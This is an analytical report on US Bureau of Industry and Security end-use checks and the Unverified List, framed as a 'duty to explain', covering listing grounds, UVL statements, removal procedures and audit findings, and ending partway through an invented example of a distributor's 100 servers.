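# US export-control end-use checks and the Unverified List as a duty to explain

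## Export controls and the duty to account for goods

Export controls are laws that restrict what people may send abroad, to whom, and for what purpose. Several US departments administer them. The State Department, for example, controls weapons, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, controls civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are authorized by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

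The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does its export-control work through two arms. Export Administration handles license applications. Export Enforcement looks for violations and tries to prevent diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a user, use or place that the rules do not authorize. Neither arm is large. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), which covered a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that Export Administration had 218 positions and Export Enforcement had 247 in fiscal 2024. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025.

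An export license specifies where a good may go, but BIS has to check separately whether it went there. Suppose shipping records show that a controlled machine tool left Ohio for a distributor abroad, and when an American official visits two years later, the distributor cannot show where it is. The distributor may have resold it lawfully and lost the paperwork, or the tool may be in a missile factory. Neither BIS nor the distributor can prove which happened. If BIS may act only on proof of diversion, the distributor can keep buying and the United States bears the risk. If BIS may act because the tool is unaccounted for, an honest firm with poor records can lose trade without having broken any rule. An international agreement on AI would raise the same question of who should bear the consequences of not knowing if one party could not account for all the chips it had bought.

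BIS uses end-use checks, inquiries that normally include a visit, to find out whether a foreign party is legitimate and what it does with US goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covered 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. Officials found signs of noncompliance in 38 checks and could not complete another 94, more than twice as many. The incomplete checks included cases where firms did not cooperate or could not be found, and cases where officials could not determine where the goods were.

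### Why US rules follow goods abroad

The EAR continue to apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the rules, every item of US origin remains subject to the EAR "wherever located". A foreign buyer that sends the item to another country makes a "reexport", and one that passes it to someone else in the same country makes an "in-country transfer". The 2018 Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, directs the President to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers by both Americans and foreign persons. If the controls ended at the first foreign port, buyers could evade them by using a middleman.

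Some goods made abroad also fall under the EAR. A foreign-made product is generally covered if controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a small group of destinations. For certain items, any amount is enough. The EAR also cover some foreign products made directly from specified US technology or software.

Even where the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply abroad, an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no right to enter premises there by force. The bureau's *Revisions to Export Enforcement Provisions* (2020) commits officials to act abroad with due care and, "to the extent possible", consistently with the host country's laws. A company that complies with the EAR must still obey its own country's laws, so it can in principle face an American request that its own government forbids it to meet. But BIS can control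 the next shipment because it can enforce the rules against the American supplier, so the consequences of a failed check fall mostly on future trade.

### Three kinds of shipment and three lists

Most trade in items subject to the EAR needs no license. Whether a shipment needs one depends on the item's classification, the destination, the user and the use. If it does, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides on that transaction. Some shipments that would otherwise need a license qualify for a license exception, which the BIS page *License exceptions* describes as an authorization to export "under stated conditions". For shipments that need neither, the exporter declares "No License Required" and, according to an older BIS booklet, certifies by doing so that the item is eligible.

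For 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported $6.5 billion of exports under its licenses and $14.3 billion under its license exceptions. Goods that carried a control-list classification but needed no license came to $152.6 billion, more than 23 times the licensed amount. An authority that reviewed only license applications would not see most of this trade before it left the country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines each party to a transaction by its role. The applicant seeks the license. The purchaser is the person abroad who contracts to buy the goods. An intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder or a bank, takes possession of the goods only to pass them to the ultimate consignee, the principal party abroad that receives them. The end-user is whoever finally uses them. One company may fill several of these roles.

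BIS publishes lists of parties that exporters must treat differently, and three of them matter here:

- The Unverified List names foreign parties whose bona fides (legitimacy and reliability as to the end use and end user of controlled goods) BIS could not verify through an end-use check.
- The Entity List names foreign parties that the US government reasonably believes to be involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved.
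- The Denied Persons List names people and companies whose export privileges BIS has withdrawn by order, for instance as the penalty for a violation.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*, the restrictions generally apply whenever a listed party has a role in the transaction, not only when it is the final recipient. The bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) explain that an exporter may need a license to use a freight forwarder on the Entity List, even if the customer is not on any list.

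The lists differ most in what they do to each kind of shipment.

| List | Shipment that needs a license | Shipment under a license exception | Shipment that needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified List | License still possible, with closer scrutiny likely | Exception unavailable | Allowed once the listed party has signed a UVL statement |
| Entity List | License still possible, but most often with a presumption of denial | Exception generally unavailable | Becomes a licensed shipment if the party's entry covers the item |
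| Denied Persons List | Barred under a standard order unless BIS authorizes it | Barred on the same terms | Barred on the same terms |

The Unverified List mainly affects exports that would otherwise leave without BIS examining the transaction first. It does not prohibit any sale outright, but it makes license exceptions unavailable for exports to listed parties and requires those parties to sign a declaration before goods that need no license can be shipped to them.

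### The four parts of a duty to explain

In this report, "duty to explain" means an arrangement in which a party must account for something when asked and faces a consequence if its account is unsatisfactory; the phrase does not come from the EAR. The arrangement has four parts: a request, an account backed by evidence, a standard for judging the account, and a consequence.

The US system has all four. The end-use check is the request. The account may be the machine itself, on the factory floor, or papers that show who has it now. The eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, the current text of section 744.15 of the EAR, sets the standard. BIS may list a party if it cannot verify the party's bona fides because a check "cannot be completed satisfactorily" for reasons outside the US government's control. One example in the section is a company that cannot demonstrate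 what became of the goods. Listing is the main consequence, though the Commerce Department's *Export Controls* guide also mentions closer scrutiny of later license applications.

The standard is the least developed of the four. Section 744.15 gives examples of failure but does not define "satisfactorily" or specify how much evidence is enough. A company therefore cannot tell from the section in advance which documents would clear it.

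A burden of proof in a trial deals with the same shortage of evidence, since it settles who loses when the facts stay unclear. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries that burden, so a defendant can say nothing and still win. A company that says nothing during an end-use check will probably lose something, though less than a convicted defendant would and on a different ground. A court that convicts has found that the defendant broke the law, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), when it puts a company on the Unverified List, has found only that it could not satisfy itself about the company. When BIS published the first such list in 2002, it explained that a failure to verify "raises questions about the suitability" of the party, which is a doubt that would not support a conviction.

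The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes the request, weighs the answer and imposes the consequence, with no neutral judge involved. BIS's *Part 766* sets out the separate proceedings it must use to punish a violation, but listing a party as unverified is not a sanction of that kind. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* provisions and the section that follows them also exempt most functions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary federal rules on agency procedure and court review.

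A duty to explain also differs from a condition for keeping a benefit. A condition binds everyone who takes the benefit, whether or not anyone asks about it, while a duty to explain begins when a particular party is asked a question. An exporter that dislikes the terms of a license exception can apply for a license instead without doing anything wrong. But if a duty to explain is a duty in the full legal sense, refusing to answer is itself a breach, and the law can punish it even if the party never wants another American product.

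### Which parts are law and which are terms of trade

By that test the US arrangement is a mixture. A foreign company must by law keep certain records and tell the truth, but giving a satisfactory account of the goods is mostly just a condition of further trade.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762* requires the holder of export records, including contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records, to keep them for five years. The five years run from the latest of the export, any later reexport, transfer or diversion the holder knows of, and the end of the transaction. Once a US agency has asked for a record, the holder may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years are up.

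Part 762 treats people inside and outside the United States differently. BIS "may" ask a person in the United States for records. It encourages voluntary cooperation, but if that fails it can issue a subpoena, which a court can enforce. A person abroad who has to keep records "shall produce" them on request. That wording is stricter, but the paragraph on persons abroad does not mention subpoenas or court enforcement.

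The record-keeping duty also does not clearly cover every foreign buyer. It applies to people under US jurisdiction who take part in a transaction, and to anyone in any country whom another provision of the EAR requires to keep records. A foreign firm that bought a machine under "No License Required" and used it in its own plant could argue that it belongs to neither group. If so, the firm breaks no record-keeping rule by having no records, but BIS may still be unable to verify the firm.

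The obligation to be truthful is wider. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, nobody may make a false or misleading statement to BIS, or conceal a material fact, in an investigation or in connection with an export. Statements remain in effect, so a company that tells BIS in January that a machine is in its warehouse, and decides in June to sell it, must report the change in writing if it is material. Breaking these rules or the record-keeping rules can lead to civil fines or a denial of export privileges. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

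A failure to answer is harder to classify. The 2018 Act lets the Secretary of Commerce "require, inspect, and obtain" records "and any other information" from anyone subject to it. The privilege against self-incrimination is no excuse for refusing, although an individual who claims it can receive immunity. On paper, then, the US government could order a company to answer questions about a missing machine. Under section 744.15, by contrast, BIS can put a company on the Unverified List because it cannot say where the machine went, without showing that it violated anything. The Unverified List is in part 744, among the controls on end users, and not in part 764's separate lists of sanctions and "protective administrative measures", such as suspending a license.

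The same logic applies before a sale. Under the 2020 revisions, if the buyer or its government prevents a pre-license check (an end-use check made before goods are shipped), BIS considers that when deciding on the license. The buyer therefore might not get the goods, even though it has committed no offense.

The UVL statement turns a condition of trade into something closer to an obligation. No rule compels a listed company to sign one, but a company that refuses cannot receive shipments of American goods that need no license. By signing, the company promises to cooperate with end-use checks and to give full and accurate information about what happened to items from the past five years. The rules on false statements apply to what it signs, so a company that lies in the statement breaks US law.

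The EAR explicitly call for an explanation in one place, the procedure for companies that report their own violations. These companies should send BIS a narrative with "an explanation of when and how the violations occurred" and supporting documents. For significant violations, both are due within 180 days of the company first notifying BIS. Even this explanation is voluntary. A company that misses the deadline commits no further violation, but it may lose some or all of the leniency it hoped for.

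## What happens in an end-use check

BIS can conduct an end-use check on the end-user, a consignee or any other party to a sale, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*. The visiting official examines the company as well as the goods, so doubts about its customers can remain even if every machine is in place.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries for fiscal 2025, of which 54 were pre-license checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Export control officers, the BIS officials posted at US embassies and consulates, did about 88 percent of the checks. For countries outside the officers' areas, BIS can send a Sentinel team of two special agents from the United States, and staff of other US agencies sometimes make the visit.

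BIS told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that it had only 11 officers and one analyst, in 10 locations, in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS's case system recorded 2,988 checks for those two years. If the officers did the same share of the checks as in fiscal 2025, each completed roughly 120 a year, or about one every two working days, including time for travel and reports.

### Checks before and after shipment

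A pre-license check takes place before the goods ship, so the officer cannot inspect them. *Regional End Use Monitoring*, a set of slides by Gonzales, a BIS export control officer in Frankfurt, for a Norwegian audience, says the check is meant to establish the foreign party's bona fides and validate the information on the license application. An officer who visits the prospective buyer of a machine tool can see whether there is a factory at the address, whether it makes anything that requires such a tool, and whether the staff know about the order.

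BIS makes few of these visits. It made 54 in fiscal 2025, fewer than one for every 500 license applications it processed in calendar 2025.

In a post-shipment verification of licensed goods, the officer can compare what is on the factory floor with what BIS approved, because the license names the parties and may set conditions on the use. Gonzales lists verifications of goods that needed no license as a separate kind, meant to measure compliance and watch for illicit diversion. Without a license to check against, the officer has to rely on the shipping papers, whatever the buyer told the seller, and the general rules on forbidden users and uses.

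In one case from the slides, a US company sold integrated circuits, transistors and amplifiers to a company in the United Kingdom. The British company gave the seller an end-user statement containing false information, and the seller believed the goods would stay in the United Kingdom. Reviewing license applications would not have caught this, because the sale didn't need a license.

Because nearly all checks follow shipment, the company under examination usually has its goods already, and the officer cannot repossess them.

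### Choosing the target

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General divides the process into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. For targeting, an export compliance specialist in BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for transactions that look risky, and submits a selection for approval. Under an annual BIS strategy, specialists are supposed to prioritize high-risk dual-use items, emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern. BIS refuses licenses for the goods that most concern it when they are bound for Russia or Belarus, so specialists look for shipments to other countries from which someone might re-export the goods there.

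Some of the warning signs that Gonzales lists for exporters can stand out in such records, including a freight forwarder named as the final destination, a roundabout route, and a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business. Others would show up only in dealings with the customer, such as a buyer who declines routine installation or becomes evasive when asked whether the product is for export.

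In practice, specialists selected checks inconsistently. When the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who handled Russia-related checks, most did not say whether they used the annual strategy, and one was not familiar with it. One searched for transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None had done a risk assessment of their region. They worked largely by hand, using spreadsheets drawn from millions of shipping records, and a senior BIS official compared the task to finding a needle in a haystack. BIS has since agreed to define how specialists should select checks.

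A company that receives a request can therefore infer very little from it. The company may have matched an intelligence report, or a specialist may have come across one of its invoices in a long spreadsheet. BIS tells companies not to read much into a request. Gonzales calls the demand for documents routine and says it does not necessarily mean that BIS has a specific concern about the recipient. This is a sensible starting point for a duty to explain, since a request that implied guilt would do damage before the company had answered. But BIS may not point to a particular anomaly, so the company has to account for the transaction as a whole.

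### Scheduling the visit

After approval, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company, or both. The officer or Sentinel team then arranges a date with the US embassy and the host government, which can delay or refuse the visit.

Meanwhile, the specialist asks the American exporter for documents. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, specialists try to get a copy of the license with its conditions, the export declaration, shipping documents, the purchase order or invoice, and a description of the product, with pictures if possible. BIS does not require specialists to collect these, but they are important because an officer who has the exporter's invoice can compare it with the customer's copy, and one who has seen a picture of the product is harder to fool with a different one.

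The exporter has its own reasons to help. In *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, a page of notes for exporters, Diaz Trade Law introduces BIS's plain-language FAQ on the checks and warns that a failed check hurts the customer and also the seller's ability to ship. The firm argues that much of the outcome is decided before anyone travels, and that an exporter protects itself by getting the license application right, keeping its papers in order and preparing its customer for the visit.

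### What the company has to produce

The best evidence is the item itself. If a company still has the machine it bought, the officer can inspect it, compare it with the product description and see how the company is using it. A serial number that matches the exporter's records ties the machine to the sale. Without that match, a company that owns several of the same model could show the same machine for two shipments.

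Documents have to cover whatever the officer cannot see. Gonzales lists the following as the usual request:

- air waybills or bills of lading, in which a carrier records what it took and where
- purchase orders, with contact details for the customer
- commercial invoices and packing lists
- technical specifications and the item's classification under the EAR
- any export license or official classification ruling

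BIS obtains and evaluates records of this kind for more than 2,000 shipments a year, according to the same slides. For a distributor, the important records are the purchase orders and invoices from its own sales, because they show who has the goods now. An officer who gets a name and address can follow the goods to the next buyer. Someone who knows the transaction also has to be present to explain it and provide the records.

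Good records may still leave gaps. The record-keeping rules mostly name broad types of document, though the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also lists serial numbers for certain firearms and shotguns. A laboratory equipment distributor could plausibly keep all the usual business records and still be unable to tell an officer which customer received which of 10 identical instruments.

Gonzales also reports that companies leave the actual end-user off license applications, rely too heavily on freight forwarders to obtain permits, or fail to look into who the end-user is. These habits make later questions hard to answer. For example, a company that did not ask what its customer wanted the goods for will have trouble telling an officer two years later.

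According to the slides, foreign consignees must tell BIS on request what became of goods subject to the EAR, as a condition of receiving them. It probably is a condition, but the cited law supports a legal duty on consignees less clearly than the slides suggest. The quoted passage of the 2018 Act directs the President to set up monitoring and places no duty on consignees, and the cited record-keeping rule may not cover every foreign buyer.

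### From the trip report to the rating

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist is supposed to enter the results, the recommended rating and any follow-up into BIS's case system within five days. A supervisor then decides the final rating and closes the check. In a 2020 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General described a somewhat larger role for the specialist, who sets a preliminary rating from all the available information before the supervisor's review.

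| Rating | Meaning | What the specialist does next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end-user is using the item in full compliance with the license terms and US export rules | Nothing further |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of noncompliance, such as unauthorized use or diversion | Adds the parties to an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Adds the parties to the watch list and may nominate them for the Unverified List |

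The watch list flags parties for closer screening when they appear in license applications. An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry into whether BIS should open a criminal or administrative case. Specialists did not always take these steps. Under BIS's internal guidance, the circumstances may warrant nominating a party to the Unverified List, but an unverified rating does not automatically lead to nomination.

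The person who decides the rating has normally not seen the site and may not have seen the evidence. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 of the Russia-related checks and found that the case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111 of them. Specialists later produced more documents for 79 of the 111 but could find nothing for seven, not even the trip report. Supervisors relied on the officer's summary, sometimes without the supporting photographs, emails or shipping papers.

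A serious weakness for the company is that it gives its account once, to the visitor, and depends on someone else to pass it on. If a distributor hands over a folder of resale invoices and the officer's summary mentions only that some were missing, the supervisor may never learn how many were there. The five steps the auditors describe also do not include a point at which the company sees the recommended rating and can correct it.

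Even people close to the system confuse the ratings. Of the 676 Russia-related checks, 544 were favorable. BIS told the auditors that almost 20 percent were "non-favorable", meaning unfavorable or unverified. When the auditors summarized this reply, they described that share as "unfavorable outcomes", although fewer than 6 percent of the checks were rated unfavorable. In most of the other non-favorable checks, BIS had been unable to find something out but had not found signs of a violation.

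### Where one rating ends and another begins

An empty address is the simplest case. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General describes a shipment's ultimate consignee, a company reportedly based in Hong Kong, that did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. The evidence supports an unverified rating rather than an unfavorable one, because a front company would be expected to have no address, but a real company could also have closed or moved, and an empty office does not show where the goods went. If BIS also had a waybill showing that the shipment left for Moscow the day after it landed, that would be a sign of diversion and, together with the empty address, would support an unfavorable rating.

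Cases of poor records are harder to classify. A distributor might tell the officer that it sold the goods to several local workshops, but have invoices for only about half of the sales. Even if the goods needed no license, nothing suggests that they left the country, and the distributor has cooperated fully, this case meets the definition of unverified, which includes cases where the officer cannot determine what became of the item.

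The rating would be less clear if the goods had come under a license that named the distributor's own plant as the place of use. The resale itself would then be a sign of noncompliance, whatever the invoices showed. If the EAR also required the distributor to keep records, the missing invoices might be a violation too. The facts would then fit the definitions of both unfavorable and unverified, and the definitions do not settle which should prevail. The choice matters because an unfavorable rating calls for an investigation, while an unverified rating may lead to a public listing.

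The third case is a company that shows the officer what it bought but uses it for something else. This is fairly easy to judge if the export was licensed. If BIS approved a machine tool for making pump parts and the officer finds it making missile parts, the check is complete and the rating is unfavorable. If the goods needed no license, a change of use may be lawful. Gonzales gives the example of freeze-drying equipment, a dual-use product that can make instant coffee or stabilize biological agents for a weapons program. A coffee company that bought this equipment without needing a license and later used it to dry fruit has given BIS no reason for an unfavorable rating, unless it lied to the seller about its plans.

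In these cases, a company with a serious violation to hide could easily be better off failing the check than admitting what it did. An admission gives BIS evidence for an investigation, while keeping the officer out may lead only to an unverified rating. The company still risks losing trade, and it gains nothing by refusing if BIS already has evidence from elsewhere. A system that depends on explanations has to penalize silence enough to outweigh this incentive, and the ratings alone do not.

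### What a visit can establish

An officer can establish that, on the day of the visit, the company occupied its address and had a machine there with the right serial number, which appeared to be doing what the company said. A favorable rating means more than this, since it is defined as full compliance with the license terms and the rules. The officer infers the rest from documents and from how the staff answer questions.

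An end-use check is weakest as evidence when the company has had time to prepare, and the company normally knows that the officer is coming. It could bring a machine back for the day, stop a forbidden production run, or try to substitute one set of servers or similar equipment for another. The exporter's papers help to expose a substitution, but they are less useful for a resale, where the distributor and its customer may hold the only records and could agree on a false version.

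Some goods are used up in manufacturing, so an officer may find little to inspect even when everyone has been honest. The dual-use products that Gonzales lists include carbon fibers, which go into golf clubs and fishing rods as well as missile parts, and thiodiglycol, a chemical used in inks and dyes that can also be used to make mustard gas. An officer can count the drums that remain but has to rely on production records for those already used.

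The problem is worse for older shipments. The specialist searched back five years, which is the basic record-keeping period under the EAR. A company could have lawfully discarded the papers for some of those shipments shortly before BIS asked for them, leaving it no way to show that it had done nothing wrong.

A visit can't show what happens after the officer leaves. The company can sell the machine the following week, and BIS would learn of it only from the company, another check, or some other source. With about 1,800 checks a year across 73 countries, most companies are unlikely to see an officer again soon.

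## What the Unverified List requires and restricts

An unverified rating has little public effect unless BIS adds the company to the Unverified List. Section 744.15 of the EAR governs when BIS may do so, how sellers must treat a listed company, and how the company can be removed.

### When BIS may list a company

Under the test, in the version the eCFR carried in August 2026, the obstacle to verifying a company must lie outside the US government's control. A check that never took place because BIS had no officer to send would not count. But the obstacle need not be the company's fault, as the three examples in the section show:

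- The company cannot show what became of the goods.
- BIS cannot confirm that the company exists or is genuine, for instance because nobody can find or contact it.
- The host government does not cooperate, and this prevents the check.

*Revisions to the Unverified List* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that added 18 parties and removed five, describes how these situations arise. A company fails to account for goods if it can neither produce them for inspection nor provide enough documents or other evidence of where they went. A government might ignore BIS's requests, obstruct the scheduling of a visit or keep postponing it. Since 2022, BIS has had a policy of 60-day deadlines for such delays.

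BIS can list a company for other, similar reasons, because the examples are not exhaustive. It can also decide not to list a company that meets the test.

Listing is not a finding that the company violated anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2024) explains that being unable to confirm a party's bona fides indicates a risk of diversion, but that BIS may not have enough information in such cases to use the Entity List. BIS is inferring risk from missing evidence, and the strength of that inference depends on why the evidence is missing. Diversion is a reasonable suspicion if a buyer of aircraft parts has vanished from its only known address, but BIS learns almost nothing about a company from a ministry's failure to answer BIS's letters.

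The published list does not separate these cases. Each entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 744* gives a country, a name, one or more addresses and a reference to the notice that added the party. The 2025 rule lists its 18 additions by country, without individual reasons. A seller who finds a customer on the list cannot tell from the entry whether the customer lost track of a shipment or its government did not cooperate.

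The Unverified List has included well-known universities as well as obscure trading firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List (UVL)* (2020) removed 40 parties, including Renmin University and Tongji University. It also added 26, including Sun Yat-sen University, which was still on the list in April 2025.

A company's own refusal to cooperate is no longer grounds for putting it on the Unverified List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped that ground in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013), because a company that keeps officials out, withholds information or lies to them can go on the stricter Entity List instead. This division depends on BIS being able to tell whether a company is unable to cooperate or unwilling to. A distributor that says it lost its invoices may be hiding them. If BIS has no way of knowing, the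 Unverified List is probably the most it can justify.

### What changes for the seller

Listing has three legal consequences. All of them govern how other people may trade with the listed company.

Sellers can no longer use license exceptions to export to a company once it is on the Unverified List. An American firm that used to ship a controlled network device to the company under an exception now has to apply for a license, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can examine the sale before the device leaves. BIS gave this chance to review sales beforehand as its reason for the restriction.

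American exporters also have to report every tangible export, whatever its value, when a listed party is a consignee or the end-user, though software sent electronically is exempt. The report, called Electronic Export Information, identifies the parties, the goods, their quantity and value, and the legal authority for the export. *The Electronic Export Information (EEI) filing to the Automated Export System (AES)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the ordinary threshold as $2,500 for each category of product, although exporters must report some sensitive shipments whatever they are worth.

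The reporting rule adds less for some destinations than for others. Exporters already have to report nearly all control-list goods sent to China, regardless of value, so listing a Chinese company mainly adds reports of small shipments of less sensitive goods. The rule also does not mention purchasers, which leaves a gap when a listed company only buys the goods and has them delivered to someone else. The other two consequences of listing do apply to purchasers.

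The remaining consequence is the UVL statement, which the seller must obtain before supplying goods that need no license. The seller doesn't need BIS's permission for such a sale, though official descriptions are sometimes unclear about this. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) says both the Entity List and the Unverified List name parties whose presence in a transaction "requires a license". For the Unverified List, that is true only of sales that needed a license anyway or would otherwise have used a license exception.

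BIS can add a company to the Unverified List without inviting public comment, but it allows some time for goods already on their way. Under the April 2025 rule, shipments that were on the dock or in transit on April 25 could go ahead on the old terms if they were exported before May 27.

The commercial damage may be greater than these rules suggest. When BIS introduced them in 2013, it expected a minimal burden, reasoning that a license application costs nothing to file and that an exporter can copy the UVL statement from the EAR. That estimate covered the exporters' paperwork but not the sales a listed company loses if suppliers avoid it. The law firm Steptoe reports that many companies do avoid listed parties. Their screening software flags the name, and they are unsure what the list means or how much risk they would be taking. A listed company can therefore lose a supplier even though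 BIS has not accused it of anything and the sale would be lawful.

### What the company promises in a UVL statement

A UVL statement is a signed and dated document that the listed company gives to its supplier. The supplier must keep it, but section 744.15 does not require anyone to send it to BIS. The signer certifies that he or she has authority to bind the company, and the company:

- gives its contact details and full physical addresses (a post office box alone is not enough)
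- agrees not to use the goods, or pass them on, in any way the EAR prohibit
- declares the end use, the end user and the country of ultimate destination
- agrees to cooperate with end-use checks on items subject to the EAR from any transaction it took part in during the last five years
- agrees to provide copies of the statement and of the trade records that the EAR require

When there is no license stating an approved use, an officer who visits later can check the end use that the company declared in writing. If the company declared that a pump was for a water treatment plant in Izmir, the officer can look for it there.

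A factory can name itself as the end user, but a distributor that buys for stock does not yet know who its customers will be. The prescribed wording has a space for the end user and no alternative for goods that do not yet have one, so a listed distributor probably has to order only for named customers or risk making a declaration it cannot support.

A company that signs the promise to cooperate, even to buy a $200 part, agrees to checks on all its transactions in items subject to the EAR over the last five years. These will often include the transaction that put it on the list. BIS explained in 2013 that it made the promise this broad so that it could settle its earlier concerns about the company as well as any about the current sale.

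Cooperation means helping a check happen on time and giving full and accurate information about where items went. A company that kept no useful records can still cooperate by signing honestly, letting the officer in, and explaining that it doesn't know where the goods are, but it may stay on the list. The promise to hand over records covers only those that the EAR already require.

A listed company that buys only licensed goods does not have to sign a UVL statement, because the statement is required only for sales that need no license. BIS considered it unnecessary for licensed sales because BIS reviews those itself. For the same reason, BIS removed a promise to accept pre-license checks that had been in its draft rule.

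One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same items between the same parties, as long as the names, descriptions and classifications remain correct. The seller then keeps a log linking each shipment to the statement. BIS expected the statement to help with enforcement, since a company that has signed it cannot easily argue that it didn't know the EAR applied to it.

### From a warning to a legal restriction

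For its first 11 years the list imposed no such conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *List of Unverified Persons in Foreign Countries* (2002) named eleven parties, nine of them in China, and advised exporters to treat the involvement of any of them as a "red flag", a reason to inquire further. An exporter could go ahead only after satisfying itself that the deal did not contribute to weapons proliferation or break another rule. If it still had doubts, it was supposed to drop the deal or take the matter to BIS.

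Even then, eleven was a small number compared with the more than 1,000 checks officials had made in 86 countries the year before, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Department Advises Exporters of Unverified End-users* (2002).

The 2002 arrangement was weak because it made the exporter responsible for resolving the doubt. BIS had tried and failed to visit the listed company, but expected an exporter with no diplomatic staff to find out more. The listed company knew the most about the goods but was not required to do anything. BIS later acknowledged that members of the public had raised concerns about how to deal with a red flag that the government itself had identified.

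The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the Unverified List in 2004 to cover parties whose existence or authenticity it could not verify. In 2008 it made obstruction of an end-use check a ground for adding a party to the Entity List, which left the two lists overlapping. A copy of the Unverified List that BIS published that year still included two of the original eleven names. Four entries had the same address, a room in a Hong Kong office building.

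The December 2013 rule, which took effect on January 21, 2014, attached the three consequences to being listed and moved the list into the EAR. BIS had received one public comment on its proposal. BIS also removed all 36 names then on the list, so that no company came under the new restrictions because of a listing that had been only a warning.

The 2013 rule was more favorable to companies in one respect. Under the 2002 notice, BIS could list a company because it was affiliated with a listed one, for example through ownership. Since 2014, BIS has been able to list an affiliate only after trying and failing to check it. This is fairer to a subsidiary with good records, but it makes evasion easier. Someone with four companies registered in one room can register a fifth, and BIS has to attempt a new check before listing it.

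### Getting off the list

A company asks for removal by writing to the director of BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis, the office whose specialists select the checks. The company must give its reasons and information that verifies its bona fides. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement decides and replies in writing. Other departments have no role, although several take part in Entity List decisions.

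The Federal Register notice of May 2026 estimated 15 hours for each removal request and about 20 requests a year for the two lists together. Getting removed is harder than applying, because a letter normally isn't enough. A company is listed because BIS could not satisfactorily complete a check on it, and under section 744.15 BIS verifies the company by completing a pre-license check or a post-shipment verification. A guide on the legal publishing site Mondaq likewise describes a successful check as the most effective way off the list.

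BIS has removed parties from the list after successful checks since the beginning. In November 2002 it removed S.B. Submarine Systems of Shanghai, one of the original eleven, because officials had recently completed a post-shipment verification at its premises. (The notice shares a page with the Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2002).) In August 2023 it removed 33 parties at once, also because of successful checks (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List*, 2023).

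BIS allows a substitute for an end-use check only where the host government's lack of cooperation makes the check impossible. In 2013 it gave the example of a visit by the US exporter, at the listed company's request, to gather enough information to satisfy BIS. The company still has to prove its legitimacy, but its government cannot keep it on the list indefinitely by ignoring BIS's letters.

BIS must remove a company from the list once it has verified the company. Section 744.15 uses "will" for removal but "may" for listing. However, a company cannot force BIS to carry out the check. The section sets no deadline for a visit or a decision, and a listing has no expiry date. In the April 2025 version of the list, 12 of the entries under China dated from June 2014. The sales behind those entries were more than a decade old, and the ordinary five-year record-keeping period had passed. Some of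 the companies may no longer exist. BIS sometimes removes companies that are no longer registered and no longer involved in US exports, as it did in 2020.

BIS can also remove a party from the Unverified List because it has added that party to the more restrictive Entity List. BIS had verified four of the five parties it removed in April 2025. It removed the fifth, Small Leopard Electronics, because it had added the company to the Entity List six months earlier.

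If BIS refuses a removal request, the company has no further appeal within the agency. In 2002 a listed party could appeal under part 756 of the EAR. The current version of that part, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, provides for appeals to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. The Under Secretary must give written reasons and may grant an informal hearing. The 2013 rule that gave listing its legal force excluded removal decisions from this procedure.

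Section 744.15 calls the Deputy Assistant Secretary's decision "the final agency action". In American administrative law, a person can usually go to court once an agency's action is final, but the 2018 Act exempts most export-control functions from the ordinary rules on court review. If a case reaches a judge, part 756 allows the government to submit classified evidence without showing it to the company.

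### An invented example: 100 servers

In an invented case, a distributor abroad buys 100 ordinary business servers from an American manufacturer in March 2024. The servers need no license. An export control officer visits in October 2025 and finds 25 of them in the warehouse, with serial numbers that match the manufacturer's records. The distributor has invoices and delivery notes for another 35, and the customers confirm they have them. For the remaining 40, it has a spreadsheet of cash sales without buyers' names. The staff answer every question, and nothing suggests that any server left the distributor's country.

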